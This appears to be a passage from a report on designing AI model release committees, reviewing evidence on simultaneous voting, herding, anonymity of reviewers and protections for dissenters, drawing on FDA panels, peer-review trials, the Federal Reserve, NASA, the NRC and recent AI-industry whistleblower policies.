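*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, compared panels' votes on 1,091 questions at 563 meetings before and after the switch, from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjustment for differences in the products, the questions and the panels' membership, the fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

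False unanimity can mislead whoever receives the verdict. The FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations, compared with 82% of majority recommendations. Some of this difference must exist because unanimous cases are clearer, but an officer who sees a 9–0 vote will probably also look less hard for problems than one who sees a 6–3 vote.

### Better discussion or less copying?

The FDA wanted to stop later voters from following earlier ones, and if it succeeded, we would expect fewer unanimous votes. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* argues that most of the change happened in the discussion before the vote. Members can stay quiet during the discussion if they expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before their own turn, but if everyone votes at once, they have to ask beforehand what the others think.

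The transcripts fit this explanation. After the switch, the share of questions that members addressed to one another rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Members' speaking time became more equal, as did the confidence and status they projected in their language.

To measure how much ground a discussion covered, the researchers used software that represents each word as a point, with similar words close together. A discussion that ranges over many subjects produces a wider cloud of points. The clouds became wider after the switch, and panels with wider clouds were less often unanimous. Once the analysis accounted for the breadth of discussion, the estimated effect of the voting rule fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers concluded that broader discussion explained 52.5% of the drop in unanimity.

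This is only slightly more than half, and the estimate of the remaining effect is too imprecise to rule out copying. Its margin of error includes both zero and values larger than the whole original effect. The measure also captures how varied a discussion was, not how useful, so ten minutes on the manufacturer's paperwork could widen the cloud as much as ten minutes on an overlooked side effect.

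The discussions may also have been richer because chairs asked members to talk more. The FDA guidance that recommends simultaneous votes also tells chairs to generate a robust discussion and ask for every member's views before the vote. The dates can't easily separate the two causes. The transcripts show simultaneous voting from August 1, 2007, and the draft guidance, the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007), dates from that November, so only a few months of meetings had simultaneous voting before the draft appeared.

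Newham and Midjord attribute the drop to copying. They analysed 10,466 votes cast between 1996 and 2014, and used the exact order of the votes to estimate who was following whom. They estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. The share of actual herd votes, the 9% mentioned earlier, is much smaller because a willing follower often agrees with the earlier voters anyway.

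Even this small share can change how a result looks. In Newham and Midjord's simulation of panels that started out undecided, herding raised the proportion of unanimous verdicts from 9% to 25%. Simultaneous votes also led to the right answer more often in the simulation, particularly when members' own information was poor. But the model leaves out discussion, so it can't show how much of the real drop came from people talking more.

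A chair can prefer a simultaneous vote without knowing which explanation is right, but should announce it before the discussion starts. If simultaneous voting helps because members ask more questions, a chair who announces the method only at the end will lose most of the benefit.

The estimates also suggest which members need the most protection. Newham and Midjord found that 55% of temporary members were prone to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. An AI developer that brings in a virologist for a single review should therefore be especially careful to get the virologist's judgment in writing first. Patient representatives were the least likely to follow earlier votes, at 32%, even though they had less precise information than regular members.

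### Did the panels' advice improve?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also followed 215 new drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved. The researchers took it as a sign that the panel had missed something if a drug later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons or needed a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest label warning).

| What happened later | Panel voted in turn | Panel voted simultaneously |
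|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning, for drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, for drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The panels did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. They recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

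The numbers are small, especially for withdrawals. If the voting rule had made no difference, there would still have been about a 10% chance that six or more of the eleven withdrawals fell in the earlier group. Drugs from the later period had also spent less time on the market, so fewer of their problems had come to light. When the researchers adjusted for this, neither the effect on withdrawals nor the effect on stronger warnings was statistically significant, and the estimate for stronger warnings was an increase after the switch.

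Only the effect on new boxed warnings was significant. The adjusted estimate implies that simultaneous voting reduced the rate of new warnings by 94%, which is hard to believe. The estimate rests on just 20 warnings, and a change in how people vote is unlikely to prevent nearly all of a panel's oversights.

Before the switch, 27 of the 70 drugs in the table (39%) already had a boxed warning when they went on sale, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. The panels may have become better at spotting dangers before approval, as the researchers think. Or the FDA may have become more willing to attach a warning from the start, whatever the panel said, which would leave fewer to add later.

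The study can't show which of these explanations is right because every panel switched at the same time, so no group kept the old rule for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest, and in September 2007 Congress gave it new powers over drug safety. The researchers reported that their findings held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, or compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a slow drift a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out the effect of something else that changed in 2007.

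The researchers could not count the good drugs that panels rejected, because those drugs rarely reach the market. An AI developer has the same difficulty with a model it holds back, because it never finds out whether releasing the model would have caused harm.

There is therefore good evidence that simultaneous votes reduce unanimity, and suggestive evidence that they improve advice. A release committee can adopt them easily, so it has little reason to wait for better proof. The benefit could be larger or smaller than at the FDA, because FDA panelists are outsiders who meet in public, while members of a release committee may share a manager and see each other every day. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that members of such a group may have more to lose by disagreeing, which would make simultaneous voting more valuable, but also that they may vote strategically to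 protect their influence.

### When reviewers see each other's scores

Before the vote, a chair has to decide how much members should know about each other's first judgments. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how specialists respond to other reviewers' scores. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 real research proposals. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range so that it lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score.

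Reviewers changed their score in 47% of these reviews, mostly by a single point, and all but one of the changes were toward the invented scores. In a control group that could revise without seeing other scores, nobody changed a score in any of the 30 reviews. The reviewers did not know who the others were and had no audience to please, so this was informational influence. If a secretary circulates scores before a discussion, some members will probably change theirs before they have heard an argument.

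Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. The researchers judged the quality of a review by how close its score was to those that others gave the same proposal, and neither difference corresponded to a difference in quality. The average after such an exchange therefore gives more weight to the opinions of men and highly cited scientists, although their reviews were no better by this measure.

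Reviewers were also more likely to lower a very high score of their own (64% of the time) than to raise a very low one (24%). If this carries over to safety reviews, a worried member may be less likely to change their mind than an enthusiastic one. But judging a grant proposal differs enough from judging a dangerous model that a chair shouldn't count on it.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

In the herding models, the first people to give an opinion have far more influence than anyone else. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers first wrote separate reviews of each submission, with scores from 1 to 6. They then read each other's reviews and the authors' reply, and discussed the submission online.

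The trial used 1,544 papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For a random half, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and for the other half they asked the most negative. Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who opened the discussion had still given higher scores in the first group, averaging 4.03, than in the second, averaging 2.76.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers with a positive opener and 25% of those with a negative one. The difference was not statistically significant, and herding would have favored the papers with a positive opener. Given the trial's margin of error, a positive opener could have raised a paper's chance of acceptance by at most about one percentage point.

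The ICML reviewers also changed their scores, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with Teplitskiy and colleagues, whose reviewers readily changed theirs. Positive reviewers who opened the discussion lowered their scores a little, and negative reviewers who opened it raised theirs. The spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups of papers. Whoever spoke first, reviewers' scores moved toward the average of the first written scores, and that average hardly changed.

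The two experiments therefore measured different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues changed which scores the reviewers saw. The ICML experiment changed only the order of speaking, and everyone could read the same reviews before the discussion began, so the first speaker had little new to reveal. Colleagues' opinions can thus have a strong effect even when the order in which people repeat them aloud has almost no effect.

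Speaking order may matter more when nobody has written anything down. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined split-vote meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. This held even when the panel voted simultaneously, although the evidence there was weaker (P = 0.045; chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 4.5% of the time).

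One possible explanation is that early speakers persuade undecided colleagues, so most members have settled by the time the last one speaks. However, seats were not assigned as part of an experiment, so later speakers may have differed in other ways, and the finding comes from a single panel. A chair can guard against the effect with little effort by drawing lots for the speaking order on each question. The ICML result suggests that this precaution will seldom change the verdict after a proper written round.

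Stelmakh and colleagues review earlier laboratory studies in which the first solution proposed often predicted the group's decision. In most of these studies the first speaker had volunteered, and volunteers may be more assertive. When one experimenter chose the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence. A manager who always speaks first is therefore a bigger worry than a colleague the chair picks at random to speak first.

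### The case for discussion

Reviewers who vote without discussion can't take into account what only their colleagues know. Suppose four reviewers have all seen the same three reassuring results, and each has also seen one worrying result that the others haven't. Each knows three reasons to call the model safe and one to call it dangerous, but together they know three reasons to call it safe and four to call it dangerous. If they vote without discussion, all four may vote "safe", and averaging their judgments won't help.

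Talking doesn't automatically solve this, because groups spend most of their time on what everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups of four students chose between candidates for student president. 83% of groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when each member knew just some of that candidate's strengths. The discussion of a model should therefore start with questions to the test team and points that only one member raised.

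Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimated what FDA panels gain from their meetings. They used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to build a mathematical model of how panel members learn from the answers they get. Removing almost all discussion from the model lowered the chance of a correct recommendation by more than 10 percentage points in eight of the fifteen committees. Halving the discussion time usually made recommendations less accurate too, even though members had received the research before the meeting.

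Canen and Iaryczower use "discussion" to mean questions to the manufacturer and to FDA staff. Their model leaves out social pressure, so it can show what members gain from the answers but not what they lose by hearing colleagues' opinions. They also found that nearly all the committees behaved as if questioning continued until every member was ready to stop. A release committee can adopt this as a rule and let any member keep a factual question open. Near a launch date, the chair will need a way to deal with a member who keeps raising questions, such as asking which answer could still change their vote.

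### The case against discussion

Other studies have checked whether separate panels agree after discussing the same case. If discussion helped people find the right answer, it should make separate panels agree more. Hofer and colleagues tested this in 2000 with pairs of reviewers who judged the quality of hospital care. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, discussion increased agreement within each pair, but reviewers from different pairs agreed no more than before.

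Grant panels show the same pattern. Fogelholm and colleagues reported in 2012 on two panels in Finland that reviewed the same 65 medical proposals. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the panels' scores after discussion agreed at 0.23, the same as the averages of the written scores reviewers had given beforehand. The scores after discussion differed by at least two points out of six on 26% of proposals, compared with 14% for the averages.

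In 2017, Pier and colleagues set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and gave them all the same applications. Discussion made reviewers within each panel agree more, but afterwards the panels agreed less with each other.

For example, two panels might rate the same model's danger out of 10. One starts with scores of 2, 5 and 8, and the other with 3, 5 and 7, so both average 5. The most worried member of the first panel argues best and everyone there settles on 7, while the least worried member of the second panel argues best and everyone there settles on 3. Both panels now look certain, and the developer's decision depends on which one it happened to ask.

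Group polarization can widen the gap. In a 2000 study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, members of about 500 mock juries privately chose a punitive award before deliberating. In 27% of the juries, the final award was at least as high as the highest that any member had wanted beforehand, so these juries did not simply compromise. Members who leaned toward a large award heard new arguments for one, and felt safer asking for more once they knew others agreed.

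### Why some exchanges help

Two large experiments found gains from talking or from sharing estimates. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, and then groups of five agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the individual answers, even when it included only four groups and the individuals numbered in the thousands.

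The Buenos Aires groups did not hear one another, so if one group talked itself into a bad answer, the others could cancel it out. A company with a single committee has no other groups to offset its errors. The grant studies don't contradict the Buenos Aires result, because they compared panels one at a time, and the average of several small panels can be reliable even when each panel is not.

Becker and colleagues (2017) found that a group's estimates can improve even when people exchange only numbers, without giving reasons. Participants saw the average answer of a few others and could revise their own. Groups became more accurate when everyone had about the same number of connections, because people whose first answers were good tended to change them less. When one person was connected to everyone, the group moved toward that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

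The result of a discussion depends heavily on which reviewers change their estimates. For example, suppose the true risk is 30%, and four reviewers estimate it at 10%, 25%, 30% and 75%, an average of 35%.

| Who moves halfway toward the average of the other three | New average |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% |
| Only the two people who were far off (10% and 75%) | 32.5% |
| Everyone except the person at 75% | 42% |

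In a model review, discussion should improve the group's estimate if the members who hold firm are the ones who know most, and damage it if they are not. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the people who held firm did tend to know most. Among the grant reviewers Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, the most cited scientists held firm, but their scores had been no better than the others'. If members are asked to state the evidence behind a judgment, the others can consider that evidence and not just the speaker's confidence and rank.

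Members should leave the yes-or-no vote to the end, and if they exchange judgments before then, they should exchange probabilities or severity scores. People who see others' numbers can revise their own slightly, and the average can improve. When people can only say yes or no, seeing others' choices tends to enlarge the initial majority, as Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found in 2022.

### Fitting the procedure to the review

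None of these studies used people who were deciding whether to release an AI model. The closest match depends on what the reviewers know and what they have to decide:

| Situation | Procedure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have seen different tests or have different expertise | All five steps, with most of the meeting spent on questions | The estimate of what questions are worth comes from a mathematical model |
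| Everyone has read the same report and nobody has questions or new facts | Average the written judgments and skip the meeting | A discussion might still have exposed an error in the report |
| The answer is a number that someone can check later | Share estimates and reasons, then estimate again in private | The clearest gains came from general-knowledge questions |
| The committee must approve or refuse a release | Simultaneous vote, announced before the discussion | Drug panelists had no stake in the launch |
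| One member is much more senior than the others | That member answers factual questions but gives an opinion only after the vote | The others may already know what the senior member thinks |
| A mistake could be catastrophic and there are enough reviewers | Two or three panels that don't talk to each other | All the panels may trust the same faulty test |

If separate panels disagree, the developer should first find out whether one panel had a fact the others lacked. If none did, the result is unclear, and the committee can apply whatever rule it set beforehand for unclear results. The developer shouldn't ask the panels to meet and settle on one answer.

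A good procedure can't make up for a badly chosen committee. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, substances that many people take as unproven treatments, despite a lack of solid evidence that they work or are safe. A few weeks earlier, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) had reported that the panel would include people who promote such products. Asking those members to write down their views first and vote simultaneously would only have recorded their views more accurately. If most members of a release committee will be judged on whether the model ships on time, the developer needs to change the membership before refining the voting procedure.

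## Anonymity and protection for people who object

A simultaneous vote hides each member's judgment only until everyone has voted. Afterwards the whole committee knows who objected, and the objector may have to keep working for someone who wanted the launch. A developer can try to keep the objector's identity hidden, or it can let the identity be known and protect the objector.

Reviewers who hear that a process is "anonymous" should ask who will be unable to see their names, because the answer determines which pressure disappears:

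| Names hidden from | What the reviewer no longer has to fear | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow reviewers | Disapproval from colleagues, and losing an argument to someone's rank | Managers may still know who said what |
| Managers | A worse appraisal, or a lost promotion or job | Colleagues who know can still disapprove, or talk |
| The developer under review | That the developer will refuse to work with this person again | The developer can still drop the whole evaluating organisation |
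| The public | Abuse, and public blame for a wrong call | All the pressures inside the company |

None of these measures does much to reduce informational influence. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment, grant reviewers did not know whose scores they were seeing, but they still changed their own nearly half the time.

### A trial of hidden names

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when reviewers can't see each other's names. At UAI 2022, an AI conference, they randomly divided papers and reviewers into two halves, with 289 reviewers in each. Usually three or four reviewers wrote separate reviews of each paper and then discussed it on a typed forum. Reviewers could see each other's names in only one half. The meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions, could see the reviewers' names in both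 halves, so the trial tested only the first row of the table above.

The researchers counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdocs as junior. They measured influence by checking whose first score was closest to the final decision on the 242 papers in each half that had both senior and junior reviewers.

| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
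| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Posts per reviewer on each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Politeness of posts (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.71 |

In the remaining papers, senior and junior reviewers tied. Senior reviewers had more influence when everyone could see who they were, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Part of the gap may exist because the half with visible names happened to have more senior reviewers (181, against 169), which would make a senior score the closest one slightly more often even if nobody deferred to anybody. Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so the extra influence could have made the decisions better or worse.

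Reviewers posted about 14% more when names were hidden, based on the counts, although the paper's summary gives about 10%. The difference just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). Nearly all the increase came from senior reviewers. Junior reviewers posted almost exactly as often either way, even though the usual argument for anonymity is that it lets junior people speak up. Perhaps well-known professors hesitate to sign half-formed comments. If the results hold up, hiding names helped junior reviewers more by making their opinions count than by getting them to post more.

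Critics of anonymity worry that it makes people rude. Rastogi and colleagues found no significant difference in politeness between the anonymous half of reviewers and the others. However, a language model scored the politeness, and its repeated ratings of the same posts had a correlation of only 0.42, so it could have missed a small difference. In a survey that fewer than a quarter of reviewers answered, those in the anonymous half felt no more comfortable expressing their opinions than the others did.

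Of 167 reviewers and meta-reviewers who answered a question about dishonesty, 12 (7%) said they had experienced dishonest behavior that they linked to visible names, all but one of them at other conferences. Some described authors who learned their reviewers' names and then pressured those reviewers. The equivalent in a model review would be a launch manager who learns which reviewer is withholding approval and pressures that person to give it.

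Anonymity can also fail because participants reveal names. One respondent recalled a meta-reviewer giving away a name in a discussion that was supposed to be anonymous, and others had seen famous researchers announce who they were to get their way. A committee that hides names therefore has to forbid its members from revealing their own. If members may choose to reveal their votes, a manager can ask to see one and take a refusal as a sign of how the member voted.

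### The case for names

Colleagues use a reviewer's name to judge how much weight to give an opinion. If someone objects anonymously that a test of pathogen knowledge is badly designed, the committee would want to know whether the objector is a virologist. Some of the UAI reviewers added that people write better reviews when colleagues can credit them, and that junior reviewers learn from seeing how senior ones work. Several suggested hiding names during the discussion and revealing them afterwards. This would preserve some of the credit and learning, but a junior reviewer who knows that the names will come out may be as cautious as one whose name is visible from the start.

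When the FDA made its panels' votes simultaneous in 2007, it kept them public. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, found that nobody involved, not even the agency's critics, seemed to have seriously considered a secret ballot. They offer four reasons. Only the last appears in the FDA's own documents, and Urfalino and Costa inferred the others.

One reason concerns conflicts of interest and builds on a distinction that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew in 1791. Some people gain or lose from a vote only if others find out how they voted, such as a doctor who hopes for more research contracts from a drug company. A secret ballot frees that doctor to vote honestly. Other people gain from the outcome itself. A doctor who owns shares in the company profits from approval whether or not anyone sees the vote, so a secret ballot protects only the doctor's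 reputation. Urfalino and Costa think that the FDA and its critics both saw experts' ties to industry as shared interests of this second kind, which a public vote at least exposes.

Some reviewers at AI developers fear retaliation, some stand to gain financially from the outcome, and some are in both positions. A contractor on a safety review who fears losing the next contract needs secrecy. But an employee whose shares will rise if the model ships can use a secret ballot to vote for personal gain unobserved. Hiding the votes of a committee full of shareholders would therefore protect self-interested voting, and the developer would do better to add members who own no shares.

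A secret ballot also fails to hide individual votes when the result is unanimous. In two counts of FDA panel votes that Urfalino and Costa report, 45% and 54% were unanimous, so a secret ballot would have hidden individual votes only about half the time. This probably overstates the problem, since some panelists who did not dare to dissent in public might have done so in secret.

The remaining two reasons are that the panels exist partly to let the public watch, and that the FDA wants each expert to explain their vote. Urfalino and Costa consider this last reason the strongest of the four. For example, when a panel voted in 2005 on whether the painkiller Vioxx should return to the market, 17 members said yes, but one of them meant only at a lower dose and another only for children. In a secret ballot, both would have counted as plain approval. A release committee can collect anonymous written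 reasons, but it can't easily ask an anonymous author to clarify them.

### What publicity does to a discussion

Names matter more when outsiders can read what each person said. The Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates provides an unusual test of this. It had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, and to publish future transcripts after five years.

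Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared how 19 members spoke in the four years before and the four years after the move to greater transparency. They expected members to prepare better because outsiders would judge them (discipline) and to avoid standing out (conformity). Both effects should be strongest in members with little experience at the Fed, whose reputations are least settled. They therefore compared the change in newer members with the change in colleagues who had 20 more years of experience, which also removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole committee equally.

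They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. In the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newer members began to cite more numbers and cover more subjects. Compared with veterans, their use of numbers rose by about half the earlier average. In the debate over setting interest rates, newer members took less part. Compared with veterans, their statements fell by 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%. Their wording also became less typical of people who disagree with the chairman, although a more direct measure of spoken disagreement showed no significant change.

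To see which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later discussed the subjects a member had raised. By this measure newer members gained influence, including over Greenspan, so the researchers judge discipline to be at least as strong as conformity. But members can take up a subject without making a better decision about it. For a safety review, the loss of questions is the bigger worry, because Canen and Iaryczower estimate that questions made drug panels more accurate.

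Formal dissents changed too, but only among the Federal Reserve governors in Washington. According to Calomiris (2019), the governors practically stopped dissenting, while the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. Both groups worked under the same publication rule, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

A release committee could try to keep its members disciplined without discouraging them from speaking up. It would publish each member's final vote and signed reasons, which members prepare in advance, or at least give them to the board. It would also record the questions and the test team's answers, but not who asked. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and one drawback is that a reader could not tell whether a particular member had asked anything.

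### Why anonymity fails in a team of six

Suppose six safety reviewers hold a secret ballot and the result is five to one. Each reviewer in the majority knows that the objector is one of the other five. One of those five asked sceptical questions all afternoon, and a colleague in the majority thinks this makes them ten times as likely to be the objector as each of the other four. The colleague can then be 10 / (10 + 4), or 71%, sure who objected. With the same clue and a single objector among 60 raters, the figure would be 10 / (10 + 58), or 15%.

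The reasons for an objection reveal even more about who objected than the count does. If a note objects that most of the model's failures on a pathogen test were really refusals, and only one of the six knows how that test works, readers will know who wrote it. Rewriting the note in neutral language hides the author's writing style, but the content still shows their expertise. Removing the technical detail would hide who the author is, but it would also remove what the committee most needs to read.

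The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked staff who had filed formal objections to answer a survey in confidence, and later had to release the study that used their answers. In NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the agency explained that it had blacked out the response rates and results for this group because there were so few objectors, and so many of their names might already be public, that even the statistics could have identified them.

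A small team can sometimes pool its comments with those of other teams, or have an outsider collect them over several reviews and report only what a number of people said. This works for complaints about the process, such as a chair who interrupts, but it is too slow for a fault in a model that is about to be released. For that, the most a small team can honestly offer is confidentiality, which means that one trusted person knows the objector's name, passes on the objection and brings back any questions. If a developer promises anonymity to a team of six and can't provide it, it may expose the person who relied on the promise, and the other five will be less likely to trust it again.

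### Objecting by name

If colleagues will work out who objected even when objections are anonymous, the organisation needs a procedure that makes objecting an ordinary part of the job. NASA and the NRC both have such a procedure.

NASA strengthened its procedure for handling dissent after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. Someone who disagrees with a decision on a space flight project can now accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down together which facts they agree on, and then each gives its position and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the head of the agency. It also goes up a separate line of engineering and safety specialists whose funding does not come from the project, so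 a project manager can't quietly hold it back.

The middle option is useful in a release committee because it lets a member who would have chosen differently, but can live with the decision, say so without starting a dispute. The other members then know that a formal dissent is serious.

The NRC separates objections by timing. Staff who disagree with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, employees and contractors can file a "differing professional opinion". The rules in NRC (2023) set out how the second procedure works:

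1. The objector normally raises the matter informally first. If that fails, they describe in writing the agency's position, their own view, and what could happen if the agency does nothing.
2. They can propose members for a panel of specialists who had no part in the disputed decision. Managers must give the objector working time to prepare the case, and a contractor can ask for extra money to cover it.
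3. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons. An employee can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners themselves. A contractor can't appeal.
4. Nobody may punish the objector, and this applies to colleagues as well as managers. The objector must still carry out work that follows from the final decision.

An objector who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on their behalf. The agency warns that this may not keep their identity confidential, partly because the public can request agency records. The agency does not accept fully anonymous filings under this procedure but may refer them to investigators instead.

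### What happened to the people who used it

A ban on retaliation doesn't stop all of it. Government Executive (2014) reported that a quarter of NRC staff who had filed formal objections said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The agency's inspector general confirmed several claims that objectors had received poor performance reviews.

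The agency's later study of reprisal, part of the 2018 release, concluded that fear of reprisal may stop staff from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. Lochbaum (2018) drew a stronger conclusion from the study, stated in the title *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The staff survey supports at least some concern. *Chillin' at the NRC*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that published Lochbaum's piece, reports that nearly a fifth of staff expected negative repercussions from using the procedure, and only 61% felt they could take the truth up the chain of command without fear. Any AI developer should accept the agency study's point that people who wrongly believe a colleague suffered for objecting will still keep quiet.

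Having their objections taken seriously may matter to reviewers as much as being safe. Under the earlier formula, reviewers who expect the committee to ignore most objections need to be more certain of a harm before they speak up. They would be more willing to object if someone with the power to change the decision answered them in writing and sometimes agreed.

Procedures like these are also slow. The NRC's target for a differing professional opinion was 135 working days, which it did not always meet. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 working days (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Drafts now get 11 to 15 working days, down from 59. Staff who review an objection will work on nothing else until they finish, and a new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days.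 Mike King, the agency's top career official, said that many of the objections were not very significant and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

The pressure for speed came partly from calls for faster licensing by Congress and in a presidential order. Quicker reviews may be shallower, and two trials are too few to tell. The screening tool is the main concern, because an objection about a danger that nobody else has noticed is likely to look unimportant to the person who ranks it. But people use the two procedures only about ten times a year, among thousands of decisions, and an answer that takes six months is often useless to the objector too.

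Only a short delay is realistic for an AI developer, and it must come before release because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A workable rule might let any safety reviewer delay a launch by up to ten working days by filing a formal objection. Two specialists from outside the project would examine the objection during that time, and the board would see both the objection and the answer. A reviewer could abuse this rule to stall a launch, so someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should be able to reject an objection that repeats an old one without new evidence.

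### Protection at AI developers

AI developers have only recently had formal protections for objectors. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Like the unused veto over METR's reviews, a threat that is never carried out can still discourage criticism, and nobody can count the criticisms that people withheld.

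Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and also gave them up. Under the 2025 version of its scaling policy, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, and the company promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this law. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation such as dismissal,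 the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The law leaves out most of the people this matters to. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes a safety reviewer on the payroll but not a vendor's rater or a freelance red-teamer. It also sets a high bar for the danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A reviewer who thinks a model gives bad medical advice, or that a colleague has softened a severity grade, would usually have to rely on other employment law or company policy.

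Two recent disputes at OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to judge what happened. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company after writing to colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world must also build solutions to the problems it studies. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed an executive who opposed its plans for adult content in ChatGPT. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue the executive had raised, and the executive disputed the reason it gave.

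When an objector and a company disagree about why the objector was dismissed, demoted or marked down, both may be sincere. The company usually can't publish a personnel file to prove its case, but a dated record helps whichever side is right. An investigator will have such a record if the objector files the concern in writing when it arises, and someone outside the objector's line of management has to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor appraisal in the following year. The approval requirement will also make it slower to remove an objector who really is bad at the job.

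### Can someone play the objector?

A committee in which nobody objects could appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose task is to argue against the plan. Everyone knows the member is only playing a role, so objecting carries no risk for them, but this also seems to be why the method often fails.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments. In the earlier one, people sat in fours behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they saw were scripted, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants who thought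 the disagreement was real then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make devil's advocacy work. Groups discussed a management problem with either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned argument, or known to support it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions. The advocate known to believe the assigned argument did no better than the other two, so asking a real objector to "play devil's advocate" was enough to lose the benefit.

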